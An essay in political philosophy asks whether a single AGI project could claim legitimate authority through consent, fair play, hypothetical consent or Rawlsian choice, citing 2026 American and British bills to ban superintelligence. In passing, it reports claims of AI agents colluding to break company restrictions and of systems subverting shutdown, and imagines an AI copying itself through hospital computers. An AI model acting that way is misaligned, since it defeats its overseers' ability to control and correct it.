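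Robert Nozick argued against the principle of fairness in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example. Some of your neighbours find a public-address system and use it to broadcast music, news and funny stories. They assign each adult in the neighbourhood one day to run it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and have enjoyed it. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you do not have to give up your day, because people cannot place you under an obligation by giving you something you never asked for.

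Simmons replies that the story depends on the difference between receiving a benefit and accepting it. You accept a benefit if you try to get it, or if you take it willingly and knowingly. The broadcasts came in through the window, so you only received them. You would have accepted them if you had gone to the neighbours, learned how the scheme worked and asked them to play a song.

If an AGI project wiped out malaria or paid money into everyone's account, people would receive the benefits without choosing to accept them. If they had to apply for the money, they would be accepting it, but not the project's authority. Alaskans apply each year for a share of the earnings from the state's oil fund, but their duty to obey Alaska's laws doesn't come from applying. A person can also want a share of AI's profits and want the work to stop. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*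 (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, a US senator, took both positions that year. In June he introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, and in September he unveiled another to ban superintelligence.

The project could state on the form that anyone who applies agrees to obey it. But $80 is nearly a month's income for someone living on $3 a day, so she could hardly afford to refuse. If she had lost her job to the project's AI, she might also be owed the money unconditionally. Taking it would then not mean she had agreed to obey the project, just as a farmer who takes compensation from a factory that flooded his field has not agreed to another flood.

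Fair play is a better argument for the research ban itself. If every other laboratory holds back from dangerous research, one that secretly trains a large model takes advantage of their restraint. The philosopher George Klosko argues that people can be obliged to do their share to provide indispensable goods, such as national defence, even if they never sought them. Protection from an AI catastrophe would plausibly be such a good.

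This seems a real reason for every laboratory to respect common limits, but it is a poor reason to obey a single project, because the project trains the models that it forbids others to train. It is like a neighbour who keeps the microphone every day and asks the rest of the street to be quiet.

### Not resisting

Few people would fight a project that could disarm any army without bloodshed. Hume describes a usurper who banishes the lawful prince and keeps such firm control of his troops that nobody rebels for ten or a dozen years. He denies that the people, who hate what the usurper has done, have tacitly consented merely because they have to live under him. He writes that people usually obey a new government "more from fear and necessity" than from any sense of duty.

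Chung and Schiff raise a similar worry about Nozick's own theory of the state, which they read as treating people's failure to resist a protective association as a kind of tacit consent. They argue that without real opportunities to dissent or withdraw, this failure to resist may be indistinguishable from imposed compliance.

Silence therefore becomes weaker evidence of acceptance as the project becomes more powerful. If nobody protested against a small company that anyone could safely criticise, it would be reasonable to think that most people did not mind it. The same silence would show almost nothing about what people thought of a project that commanded every army and could read every message.

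### Two bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in two of the countries that Forethought wants as founders of its project proposed outlawing superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the American bill on 23 September. According to Fortune, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition nearly covers AGI, so the bill might make building a single AGI project's main product a crime in the United States.

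The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted it, has published a text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its definition of superintelligence covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This is close to Forethought's description of what the first AGI project might be able to do. The prohibition in the published draft also binds the Crown, so it would apply to a government project, and good intentions would not be a defence for developers.

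Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Fortune considered the American bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the British bill, but that the government refused. The British bill is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law.

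Even if the bills fail, their sponsors have publicly rejected what a single AGI project would do, so nobody can infer their tacit consent from the roads they drive on or the chatbots they use. Bernie Sanders also objects to leaving the decision to a few companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his Senate office, quotes him as saying that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future".

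Conduct sometimes binds people whatever they say. A man who eats a restaurant meal while announcing that he will not pay still owes the money. The project's case differs because it would not own the world it regulated, as the restaurant owned the food, and its opponents would have nowhere else to live, whereas the man could have eaten somewhere else.

The refusal of the bills' sponsors does not show that other people have refused. Defenders of the project could argue that the bills suggest Britons and Americans can object openly without punishment, which makes everyone else's silence look more like acceptance. This is a fair point about how safely people can object in those two countries today, but nobody has put a particular project to the public and explained that silence would mean yes. A Briton who has never written to her MP about arms exports has not agreed to them by staying silent,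 and recent polls suggest that many people who have said nothing in public about superintelligence would object if someone asked them.

Defeating the bills would not amount to consent either, because legislators can oppose a ban on superintelligence for reasons that have nothing to do with a single project. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the American bill would prohibit. The announcement by Bernie Sanders’s Senate office gives this some support, since it proposes to ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands and also reports that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI worked together to break the company's restrictions. But someone who opposed the bill to keep today's products legal could still refuse to be ruled by one developer.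 The sponsors' dissent also counts even if the bill is badly drafted, just as a member of Simmons's board can object to a Tuesday meeting without suggesting a better day.

Some of the American bill's supporters work for the companies whose research it would restrict. Fortune names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Both are paid by companies trying to build AGI, so anyone who inferred consent from accepted benefits would have to count them among the most willing.

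## Hypothetical consent: whether imagined agreement can bind

People who never voted for a single AGI project, and whose silence doesn't show consent, might still have said yes if somebody had asked them. The project's defenders could therefore claim that people would accept its rule, rather than that they already have. This argument from hypothetical consent avoids many practical problems, since nobody has to organise a world referendum and it doesn't matter whether anyone can emigrate. But it is hard to explain how an agreement that never took place could give anyone a right.

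### Three imagined answers

Suppose that a dairy farmer in Uruguay and her brother have never had any say in the project. Its defenders could make three different claims about people like them:

1. They would agree if somebody asked them today. The project has read surveys of Uruguayan farmers, and predicts that the sister would vote for a worldwide ban on rival research.
2. They would agree if they knew more. The brother would vote no, because he thinks AI companies invented the danger to sell their products. The project argues that he would change his mind if he spent a month studying its safety tests.
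3. They would agree if they had to choose fairly. The project looks for terms that people would accept without knowing whether they would turn out to be dairy farmers or members of its board, as the choosers imagined by John Rawls do.

In *Normative Consent and Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund distinguishes claims based on a particular person's attitudes from claims based on a general standard, such as rationality. Doctors who wonder what a patient in a coma would have wanted are trying to find out about her, whereas a philosopher who works out what any rational person would accept doesn't need to know anything about her.

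The prediction about the sister is a claim about her attitudes, and the claim about fair choosers rests on a standard. The claim about the brother can start as the first kind and become the second. The project might first imagine that he has read some test results, then that he no longer distrusts foreign companies, and then that he weighs risks as its own economists do. The imagined brother would eventually agree, but only because the project had removed every opinion that made the real brother disagree.

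A project free to choose among the three claims could nearly always find one that supported it. The claims also need different evidence. Asking the sister would test the prediction about her, but her answer would make the prediction unnecessary. Ryan Greenblatt's panel of 100 people, who would study AI for several months, is a rough test of what better-informed people would think. No survey could show what fair choosers would accept, because nobody is in their position.

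### Kant's test of laws

Immanuel Kant used imagined agreement to judge laws. Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), denied that a contract among all the members of a people could ever have been a historical event. He called the original contract an "idea of reason", and thought that it should guide legislators in the following way:

1. A legislator should make only laws that could have come from the united will of the whole people.
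2. If a whole people could not possibly agree to a law, the law is unjust.
3. If they could possibly agree to it, everyone has a duty to regard it as just, even if the people would probably reject it at present.

Kant's example of an unjust law is one that makes a certain class hereditary rulers. He also argues that if everyone pays a war tax in proportion, people who think the war unnecessary can't call the tax unjust, since the war might be unavoidable. But if only some landowners of the same class have to pay, the whole people could never agree to the tax.

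A limit on large training runs that applied to every laboratory would resemble the general tax. Someone who thought AI was harmless could not call the limit unjust for that reason alone, because the danger might be real. Exempting one developer looks more like exempting favoured landowners. People could still agree to an exemption that served them all, just as they let the police carry weapons that others may not. It is much harder to see how they could agree to a board that chose its own successors for ever. Kant rejected hereditary rank because it stops other people from rising by talent, hard work and luck, and such a board would do the same to everyone it didn't choose.

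Kant thought that a ruler who treats his subjects as children, and decides for them how they ought to be happy, runs "the greatest conceivable despotism", even if he is kind and the results are good.

Kant's test is better at ruling out bad laws than at showing who may make laws. Two projects, one American and one Indian, might each publish rules that a whole people could accept, but they could not both hold a monopoly. Kant addressed his test to rulers already in power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought subjects must obey the head of state even when the laws are unjust, so passing the test can't be what gives a ruler authority in his theory.

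It is also easy to imagine a united people if some of them are left out. Kant denied the vote to women, servants, shop assistants and barbers, all of whom still had to obey the law. A project that consulted only the imagined will of Forethought's nine founding countries would leave out most of humanity.

### The poker hand and the house

Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973), a critique of Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". His objection applies to any defender of the project who treats imagined agreement as binding, like a signed contract, and not only as a test of laws.

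Dworkin imagines two people playing poker who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have accepted the suggestion if someone had raised the possibility before the game, but he never actually agreed to it, so he isn't bound by any agreement. The real argument against him is that throwing the hand in is obviously fair, and saying that he would have agreed is only a vivid way of making that argument.

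An actual agreement has force independent of the reasons for making it. A person who signs a contract after miscalculating her interests generally has to keep to it. An imagined agreement has no more force than the reasons behind it, and sometimes those reasons have none. Suppose Uruguay would have joined the project in 2027 if its members had threatened to cut off trade, but they never made the threat. The members can't now hold Uruguay to the promise they would have extracted.

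What people know also matters. Dworkin says he might have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning on Tuesday that it was valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Most people in 2026 would probably sell any claim to the asteroid belt for very little. If AI made asteroid mining profitable, the project could not take the asteroids on the ground that people would once have sold them cheaply.

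Under Dworkin's objection, imagined agreement can help show that terms are fair, but it cannot bind anyone to them. Surveyors, for example, estimate a house's market value by working out what a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on. Suppose they correctly value a house at £400,000. A man who leaves that sum on the doorstep and moves in while the owner is on holiday has paid a fair price, but he is trespassing because the owner never agreed to sell.

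The valuation still shows that an offer of £200,000 would be poor. If a railway company has a legal power to buy the house for a new line, the valuation also helps settle how much the company should pay. But the company's power to buy comes from the law, and an accurate valuation could not have created it.

Negotiators could test Forethought's draft treaty by asking whether countries would agree to give one member 52% of the equity if none of them knew which country it would be. If the answer was no, the negotiators would have a good reason to rewrite the clause. If it was yes, the clause would probably be fair, but the project would still have no right to impose it on a country that hadn't joined.

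Simmons makes a similar complaint about all theories of this type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks they confuse showing that a state is worth having with showing that it has a right to people's obedience, which requires their actual consent. The entry replies on behalf of Rawls, who was asking how citizens of a democracy may rightfully coerce one another. In a democracy, the people who live under the laws also create the right to make them. That reply would do little to help an AGI project, because most of the people under its rules would have no part in running it.

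### The unconscious patient

The best argument for giving imagined agreement a larger role starts from the exception for medical emergencies that the court allowed in Schloendorff's case. If a man arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding, nearly everyone thinks a doctor may give him a transfusion without waiting for him to wake, and part of the reason seems to be the belief that he would agree.

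Dworkin accepts the example. He thinks the man's probable consent would help to justify the transfusion even if the man later converted to a religion that forbade it and condemned the doctor. Unlike in the painting case, the man's will already favoured treatment, so he lost nothing when the doctor went ahead. The doctor relies on what this man would say now if he could speak, not on what an improved version of him would say, so her claim is of the same type as the prediction about the farmer.

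Suppose that one night the project discovers an AI system copying itself through hospital computers in 40 countries. Its engineers think they have six hours to shut down the data centres that the system runs on, and they do so without asking anyone. The project could defend itself as follows:

1. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without his consent if waiting would kill him and he would agree if he could.
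2. The world was in similar danger, and there was no time to ask people.
3. Nearly everyone would have agreed to the shutdown.
4. Therefore the project was permitted to act as if they had.

This is a good argument for what the project did that night. A few data centre owners might have refused, but the project can answer them without appealing to consent, since people may generally stop a machine that is attacking hospitals even if its owner objects.

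The project's defenders might go further and argue that it should keep a permanent monopoly on advanced AI because another system could escape next month. The comparison with the patient is much weaker for that claim.

Unlike an unconscious patient, humanity can be consulted before an emergency. Nobody could put a question to eight billion people in six hours, but the danger has been a public issue for years, and the Security Council discussed it in September 2026. A surgeon who watched a tumour grow for a year, saw the patient every week and said nothing until she fainted could not claim that there had been no time to ask. Patients often give instructions before an operation about what doctors should do if something goes wrong, and governments could likewise settle in advance what an AI developer may do in an emergency.

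The project also knows less about people's wishes than the doctor does. She can presume that a stranger wants to live, and often only one treatment will save him. The project can't infer from people's wish to survive which kind of protection they want, and many American voters would choose safety standards over a ban. The sponsors of the two bills to outlaw superintelligence have already stated their objection, like a patient who carries a card refusing blood.

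The doctor's permission to treat an unconscious man ends when he wakes. A monopoly on AI research has no such natural end, and the project would decide for itself when the danger had passed. It would then be like a doctor who keeps her patient sedated because he might have another accident. The example also can't show that the man has a duty to obey, since an unconscious person can't follow orders.

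A doctor also has little reason to pretend that a patient is unconscious, and a nurse can see for herself. If the project's board declared an emergency, the declaration would leave it in charge of the world's most valuable technology, perhaps on evidence that nobody outside could check. The Roman Republic partly solved this problem by having a consul appoint the dictator, usually at the Senate's request, and limiting the dictator's term to six months. Julius Caesar escaped that limit by having himself made dictator for life in 44 BC.

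Governments could copy the Roman arrangement by letting an outside body declare an AI emergency and by ending the project's powers after, say, 30 days. That would be an improvement, but the project would then get its permission largely from the body that appointed it, so imagined consent would matter less.

### Enoch's deep commitments

David Enoch, a philosopher who works on autonomy, has tried to explain why imagined agreement matters in the hospital. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares several patients who need blood. All of these are unconscious:

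- a patient who would gladly accept the transfusion
- a Christian Scientist who would refuse it because of her faith
- a man who would refuse it because he is terrified of needles

Enoch thinks that doctors may treat a willing patient or a man who fears needles, but he finds it more troubling to give blood to a Christian Scientist, even if it would do her just as much good. She sees her faith as part of who she is, whereas the frightened man would probably be glad to lose his fear. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent matters when it reflects a person's deep commitments.

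Critics object that imagined consent adds nothing to the justification. A patient who would agree to a transfusion would do so for some reason, such as wanting to see her children grow up, and that reason already justifies the transfusion. Enoch answers that the doctor doesn't need to know the reason. The doctor may treat her whether she is afraid of death or wants to finish a philosophy paper, so it makes sense to explain the permission by the fact that she would agree.

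What someone would say is not always a good guide to her commitments. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who would give in and accept blood if he woke up facing death, but Enoch admits he isn't sure what doctors should do while the man is unconscious. An AGI project would meet many such cases. A woman who thinks nobody should build superintelligence might still accept the project's help if it offered to cure her dying son. The project could predict her answer correctly and learn nothing about whether she accepted its rule.

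A hospital can treat each patient differently, and the project could do the same in some matters. It could give AI tutors to families who want them and leave the Amish alone. Other decisions have to be the same for everyone, including how fast to develop AI, whether to create machines that might be conscious, and who may settle other planets. Suppose the project had to make 20 such decisions, and each one suited the deep commitments of 95% of people. If the disagreements were unrelated, only about 36% of humanity (0.95^20) would find every decision acceptable. At least one decision would violate the deepest commitments of each of the remaining five billion or more people. In practice, the same people tend to object to several decisions, so the share who accept them all could be higher, but 95% agreement on whether to create conscious machines is already a generous assumption.

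Even a perfect fit would not satisfy Enoch. He distinguishes between two things people want from autonomy, which are living in keeping with their commitments (nonalienation) and having the last word on certain matters (sovereignty). His daughter sometimes worries about his health and won't pass him the salt at dinner. Her refusal doesn't threaten any of his deep commitments, but if he insists, the decision is his and she is overriding it.

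Hypothetical consent can help with nonalienation, as when a doctor acts on the commitments of a sleeping patient. It can't protect sovereignty, because respecting someone's right to decide means respecting the decision she actually makes. Enoch thinks that political authority is largely a matter of sovereignty, and he calls attempts to base it on hypothetical consent "hopeless". He grants that a government would have something in its favour if its policies suited everyone's deep commitments, but such a government could still be a dictatorship.

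The point applies especially to superintelligence, which might one day predict people's wishes better than their families can. A project with such a system could claim that voting had become unnecessary. If Enoch is right, better predictions would help the project serve people well but would do nothing to give it a right to rule them.

### The flight attendant

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) takes a different approach, which doesn't depend on whether people would agree. He describes a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a plane crash. She tells a passenger called Joe that she needs him to do as she says, and he refuses. Under Locke's theory, she has no authority over Joe, and Estlund remarks that Joe would then have escaped her authority by being despicable.

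Estlund thinks that Joe has to obey anyway, and calls the basis of this duty normative consent. His argument has five steps:

1. Consent to authority doesn't always count. It is void if someone obtained it by force, and most people think that nobody can validly agree to become a slave.
2. A refusal can be void too, and a refusal to accept authority is sometimes void because it is wrong to refuse.
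3. A person whose refusal is void has the same duties as if she had validly agreed.
4. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse to accept the attendant's authority.
5. Therefore he has a duty to obey her.

Joe's duty to obey her covers some of her mistakes. If she tells him to fetch bandages when he correctly thinks they need water first, he should normally still fetch the bandages. He has this duty even if she never asked for his agreement. Refusing would not have released him from it, so Estlund sees no reason why lacking the chance to refuse should release him.

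Gopal Sreenivasan criticised the theory in a 2009 article, which Enoch cites for the objection that the appeal to consent is unnecessary. In the crash example, the injured need help, the passengers have to work together, and the attendant has the training to direct them. These facts make it wrong for Joe to refuse his agreement, but they also seem to give him a duty to follow her instructions without any appeal to consent. Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to this objection because it depends entirely on why refusing would be wrong, whereas a doctor needn't care why a patient would agree to a transfusion.

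Estlund replies that a fact can explain something even if a further fact explains it in turn. A ball hitting a window explains why the window broke, even if a child's throw explains why the ball hit it. This is a fair answer to the claim that a duty to consent could never explain authority, but it doesn't show that such a duty does explain it in Joe's case. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund acknowledges that he offers little positive argument for several central parts of his theory, and defends them as provisional steps worth exploring. One of those critics, William Edmundson, concludes in *Consent & Its Cousins* (2011) that consent theories, including Estlund's, lack too many of the virtues of real consent to establish a duty to obey the state.

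The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further doubt about Estlund's third step. If Joe's refusal is void, perhaps he has done nothing of moral importance, and his duties remain as they were before the attendant spoke. He would still have to help the injured, but nobody could treat him as having agreed to her authority.

The critics seem to have the stronger case, but the dispute matters less to an AGI project than it might appear. If Sreenivasan is right, the project's defenders can still argue that the danger from AI gives people a duty to obey, as long as they stop calling this a form of consent. Either way, they have to show that refusing the project would be wrong.

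### When refusing a project would be wrong

Joe's refusal is clearly wrong because of several features of the crash, and an AGI project would need to match them.

| After the crash | For an AGI project |
|---|---|
| People will die without immediate help | The danger from AI is grave and near |
| Nobody else can organise the rescue | No regulated industry, treaty or other project would deal with the danger acceptably |
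| Passengers know that attendants have safety training | People have good evidence that the project is competent and honest |
| Her orders concern only the rescue | The project's orders concern only the danger |
| Her authority ends when the emergency crews arrive | The project gives up its power at a time that it doesn't control |

The project could not meet the first requirement by promising enormous benefits. Estlund imagines a man whose religion is true and who wants to build a temple of great objective value. Other people still have no duty to obey his orders to help build it, although they would have a duty to help him save someone from drowning. A project to cure ageing or settle the galaxy is like building the temple. It comes closer to the rescue only if its orders are needed to prevent a catastrophe.

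The need for this particular project is harder to establish. Nicolas Frank, in *Against Normative Consent* (2016), points out that a duty to agree usually leaves people some choice about what to agree to. If he has promised to lend his neighbours one garden tool a month, he must agree to lend them something, but he can offer a rake when they want the hedge trimmer. If he had already promised them the hedge trimmer at a set hour on Saturday, they wouldn't need his further consent. Frank concludes that normative consent is either unnecessary, because the exact duty already exists, or too unspecific to require obedience to one government.

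People probably have a duty to cooperate against an AI catastrophe. They could fulfil it by supporting common safety rules for several developers, a pause on dangerous research, or a single project, and someone who backs one of these doesn't act wrongly by refusing another. Joe had no such choice, but he would have had one if two attendants with equally good plans had been giving orders at opposite ends of the plane.

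The researcher in Nairobi also differs from Joe in her reasons. Joe refuses to help people who are bleeding in front of him, while she may have studied the evidence and concluded that several regulated laboratories would be safer than one. Forethought leans towards a similar view about Western AGI development, so hers is hardly unreasonable enough to void her refusal. But if regulation failed and one project became the only remaining protection against an imminent disaster, she might have a duty to follow its safety orders, including some mistaken ones, until the danger passed.

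Even that duty would not entitle the project to use force. Estlund observes that a person who wrongly refuses to lend his car still makes it wrong for anyone else to take it. A void refusal of authority is different because it gives the person a duty to obey without permitting others to interfere with her body or property. If the researcher ignored an order she ought to follow, the project would need a separate justification for seizing her computers, such as protecting people endangered by her experiment.

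## What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance

Dworkin objects that imagined agreements bind nobody, and this defeats any claim to authority that rests only on hypothetical consent. Even if he is wrong, and people must accept whatever they would have agreed to under fair conditions, a single AGI project would still have to show that they would have agreed to its authority. Its best argument is that rival developers are more likely than a single project to cause human extinction, and that people who didn't know their own place in the world would put survival first.

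### Rawls's original position

The philosopher John Rawls described the best-known version of fair conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides who they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these people, whom Rawls calls the parties, don't know their sex, race, class, talents or religion, but they do know general facts about economics, psychology and politics. Each wants as much as she can get of what Rawls calls primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and self-respect, because these are useful whatever kind of life she turns out to want.

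The veil stops people from exploiting a strong bargaining position. In Locke's story, people know what they own when they agree to form a state. Women and people without property might then rationally accept a constitution that denied them the vote, to gain the benefits of government. The parties in the original position would refuse, because any of them might turn out to be poor or a woman. Talks on a treaty like Forethought's would resemble Locke's story more than Rawls's, since the US and Uruguay would both know that the US was ahead in AI.

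Rawls argues that people behind the veil would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including the right to vote and to stand for office. The second allows inequalities of wealth and power only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off as much as possible. The liberties have priority, so a society may not give them up for more wealth.

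These principles seem to rule out a self-appointed board with power over everyone. The project's defenders could reply that Rawls wasn't thinking about extinction, and that people must survive to benefit from a vote. Whether the parties would make an exception for AI depends on how they deal with risk.

### Playing safe or maximising welfare

Rawls thinks the parties would play safe by following a rule called maximin. They would look at the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome was best. In everyday life this can be silly. If one lottery ticket pays either nothing or £100, and another pays either a penny or £1, maximin tells you to take the second for the sake of the penny. Rawls gave an example of this kind himself, and thought maximin made sense only when three conditions held:

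1. The choosers have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The cautious choice guarantees something they can live with, so they care relatively little about getting more.
3. The other options could lead to results they could not accept.

In Rawls's view, all three conditions hold when the parties compare his principles with utilitarianism, which might sacrifice some people's freedom to make others happier. The choice will shape their whole lives, and they can't renegotiate it. Even someone who loves gambling should choose cautiously, because she might otherwise grow up in a society that forbids gambling.

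John Harsanyi, an economist who had proposed a similar test before Rawls, thought the parties should assume they had an equal chance of being anyone. They should then choose the option with the highest average expected welfare, found by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a New Yorker who follows maximin chooses a dull job at home over a much better one in Chicago because the plane to Chicago might crash.

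Rawls's defenders can answer that his conditions exclude ordinary decisions such as taking a job. People also insure their houses against fire without being unusually timid. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether choosing between one AGI project and several is more like taking a job or insuring a house.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose the parties have to choose between a single project and rival projects. On a common view, a single project would reduce the risk of extinction by ending the race, but increase the risk of tyranny by concentrating power. The figures below are invented, but they reflect this view.

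| Outcome | Chance with a single project | Chance with rival projects | Value to the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 15% | 0 |
| Lasting tyranny | 20% | 5% | *t* |
| A good future | 75% | 80% | 100 |

The letter *t* stands for the value of living under the tyranny, which people would judge differently. Under Harsanyi's rule, the two options are worth:

- Single project: (0.05 × 0) + (0.20 × *t*) + (0.75 × 100) = 75 + 0.20*t*
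- Rival projects: (0.15 × 0) + (0.05 × *t*) + (0.80 × 100) = 80 + 0.05*t*

The single project has the higher expected value if 0.15*t* is greater than 5, so *t* must be above about 33. Someone who thinks life under the tyranny would be half as good as life in the good future (*t* = 50) should choose the single project, which has an expected value of 85 compared with 82.5 for the rivals, but at *t* = 20 they should choose the rivals, by 81 to 79.

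Harsanyi's chooser might be anyone in the tyranny, so *t* has to be an average. If 1% of people lived as well as they would in the good future and everyone else lived at 20, the average would be 20.8, and the chooser would prefer the rivals. The rulers' comfort hardly affects the average, because if the project had a board of 20, the chance of being on it would be about one in 415 million.

Maximin doesn't favor either option. Both could lead to extinction and both could lead to tyranny, so their worst outcome is the same whether extinction or tyranny is worse. Comparing the second-worst outcomes doesn't break the tie. Even if the project's engineers cut the risk of extinction to one in a billion, the tie would remain, because maximin doesn't account for how likely an outcome is.

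A cautious chooser might instead try to minimise the chance of the worst outcome. She would prefer the single project if she thought extinction was worst (5% against 15%) and the rivals if she thought tyranny was worst (5% against 20%). If she found both equally unacceptable, she would add the two risks and choose the rivals, because their total is 20% and the single project's is 25%.

Rawls probably wouldn't have wanted the parties to use maximin here. They lack reliable probabilities, which is one reason to use it. But neither option guarantees an outcome people could live with, and without that guarantee the parties have much less reason to ignore the chance of a better result. The natural response is to look for safer versions of both options.

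Suppose designers found safeguards that reduced the single project's risk of tyranny from 20% without increasing the risk of extinction. If tyranny were as bad as extinction, the single project would become the better choice once its risk of tyranny fell below 15%. If tyranny were as far below extinction as the good future is above it (*t* = −100), that risk would have to fall below 10%. On these figures, the case for a single project depends heavily on whether anyone could restrain its board after the project had superintelligence.

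The veil can't settle that question, because it hides the parties' identities without giving them any information about how a project would behave. If they had no evidence, they might follow the principle of insufficient reason and give every outcome the same probability. Extinction, tyranny and a good result would then each have a one-in-three chance in each future, and Harsanyi's rule would also produce a tie. Rawls also tells the parties to rely only on general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. The risk that one AGI project would become a tyranny is neither, so two people who disagree about it today would probably still disagree if they forgot who they were.

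### Existential risk and the right to vote

A more developed argument for letting the parties give up political equality comes from Porter and Gibbons (2024), in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*. They don't discuss a single AGI project, but its defenders could borrow their reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. The parties must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.
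2. No generation would want earlier ones to have followed principles that put its existence in danger, so the parties would care greatly about existential risk.
3. Democracies have trouble with distant, unlikely and complicated dangers. Most voters know little about them and have little reason to think carefully about them, and politicians who want to win the next election favour quick results.
4. It is therefore doubtful that democracy always minimises existential risk, and some other system might do better.
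5. So the parties have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice.

Porter and Gibbons would replace the requirement of democracy with "political experimentalism", which would let societies try some non-democratic systems and compare the results. One system might give more power to better-informed voters, and another might choose legislators by lot. Porter and Gibbons compare the parties behind the veil to a man betting on several horse races who has no time to study the field but sees one colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses might be in worse shape, but he has reason to doubt that the colt, which stands for democracy, will win every race.

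The comparison is a little unfair to democracy. Existing democracies are richer than existing autocracies and less prone to famine. Porter and Gibbons accept that democracies have the better record, but suspect that liberal institutions may deserve much of the credit. They also point out that most possible systems have never existed. That is true, but it leaves them with only a doubt about whether democracy is always best, which is much weaker than evidence that some particular replacement would be better.

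Porter and Gibbons argue only that the parties have "significant (but not necessarily all-things-considered)" reason to drop the requirement of democracy, and they don't try to weigh every reason for keeping it. They leave the rest of Rawls's principles in place, so a non-democratic system would still have to protect freedom of conscience, offer fair equality of opportunity, and allow only inequalities that benefit everyone. They also expressly exclude what Rawls called "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government".

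An AGI project that accepted all these limits would be far less threatening than the one Forethought fears. But nobody could be sure that it would go on accepting them. This matters because Porter and Gibbons, following the philosopher Toby Ord, count permanent and universal oppression as an existential catastrophe, as well as extinction. If the tyranny in the invented example could never end, the single project would have a 25% risk of existential catastrophe and the rivals only 20%. A party who accepted Porter and Gibbons's whole argument and believed those figures would therefore reject the single project.

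Experimentalism also requires experiments that can fail safely. If New Zealand chose its legislators by lot and the results were poor, its people could go back to elections, and other countries would learn from the mistake. A worldwide project would leave no other country to compare it with, and if it had a decisive advantage, people might have no way to end it.

The project's defenders could reply that a race between rivals is an irreversible experiment too, since one careless laboratory might kill everyone. This is correct, so neither option is a safe default. But experimentalism then loses its main attraction, which is that people can find out what works before they commit themselves. At best, the parties are still comparing two gambles, as they were with the invented figures.

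Another reply to Porter and Gibbons comes from Rawls's argument about self-respect. He thought people with little sense of their own worth find few things worth doing, and that citizens of a democracy get part of that sense from having equal political standing. A society with equal votes has no "passive citizens" who must rely on others to protect their interests. The parties would want this standing, so they would be reluctant to accept a system that publicly gave other people more say.

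Porter and Gibbons set this argument aside when they judge the overall balance, but they deny that political inequality must be insulting. They point to judicial review, under which a few judges can strike down laws that elected representatives have passed. Most citizens don't conclude that the judges are morally superior to them. The comparison works for a safety regulator with special powers but is less convincing for a permanent board, because citizens can usually change the constitution their judges interpret, and in many countries the politicians they elect help choose the judges. People under the board would know that neither they nor their children could ever have either kind of control.

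Rawls adds that the parties may not make promises they couldn't willingly keep after the veil lifts, a problem he calls the strains of commitment. If a woman agreed to the single project and then ended up under a tyranny, her sense of justice would probably no longer lead her to support it. Porter and Gibbons can say that their liberal alternatives would protect her basic interests, so she would have no reason to go back on the agreement. A project that couldn't rule out tyranny couldn't give her that assurance.

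Self-respect still has limited weight in this choice. Rawls allowed unequal political liberty if the people with less of it would accept the inequality in return for better protection of their other freedoms. A ten-point fall in the risk of extinction would protect a great deal, and many people would give up their vote for it if they were confident of keeping everything else. The parties might well accept a temporary, well-supervised, unelected safety authority in return for a reduction that large, but they would need much better evidence before accepting a permanent one.

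### Persons, peoples and later generations

Rawls originally put only the members of one society behind the veil. A project with power over the whole world needs a larger group, and what people would choose may depend on who is included.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls used the original position a second time to find principles for relations between countries. Here the parties represent whole peoples, meaning organised political societies. Each people has equal representation whatever its size, so Iceland, with about 400,000 people, counts for as much as India, with well over a billion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Further Topics on the Original Position*). The representatives don't know how large or rich their society is, and they mainly want to keep it just. Rawls thought they would agree on eight principles, including respect for every people's independence, a duty not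 to intervene in one another's affairs, and respect for human rights.

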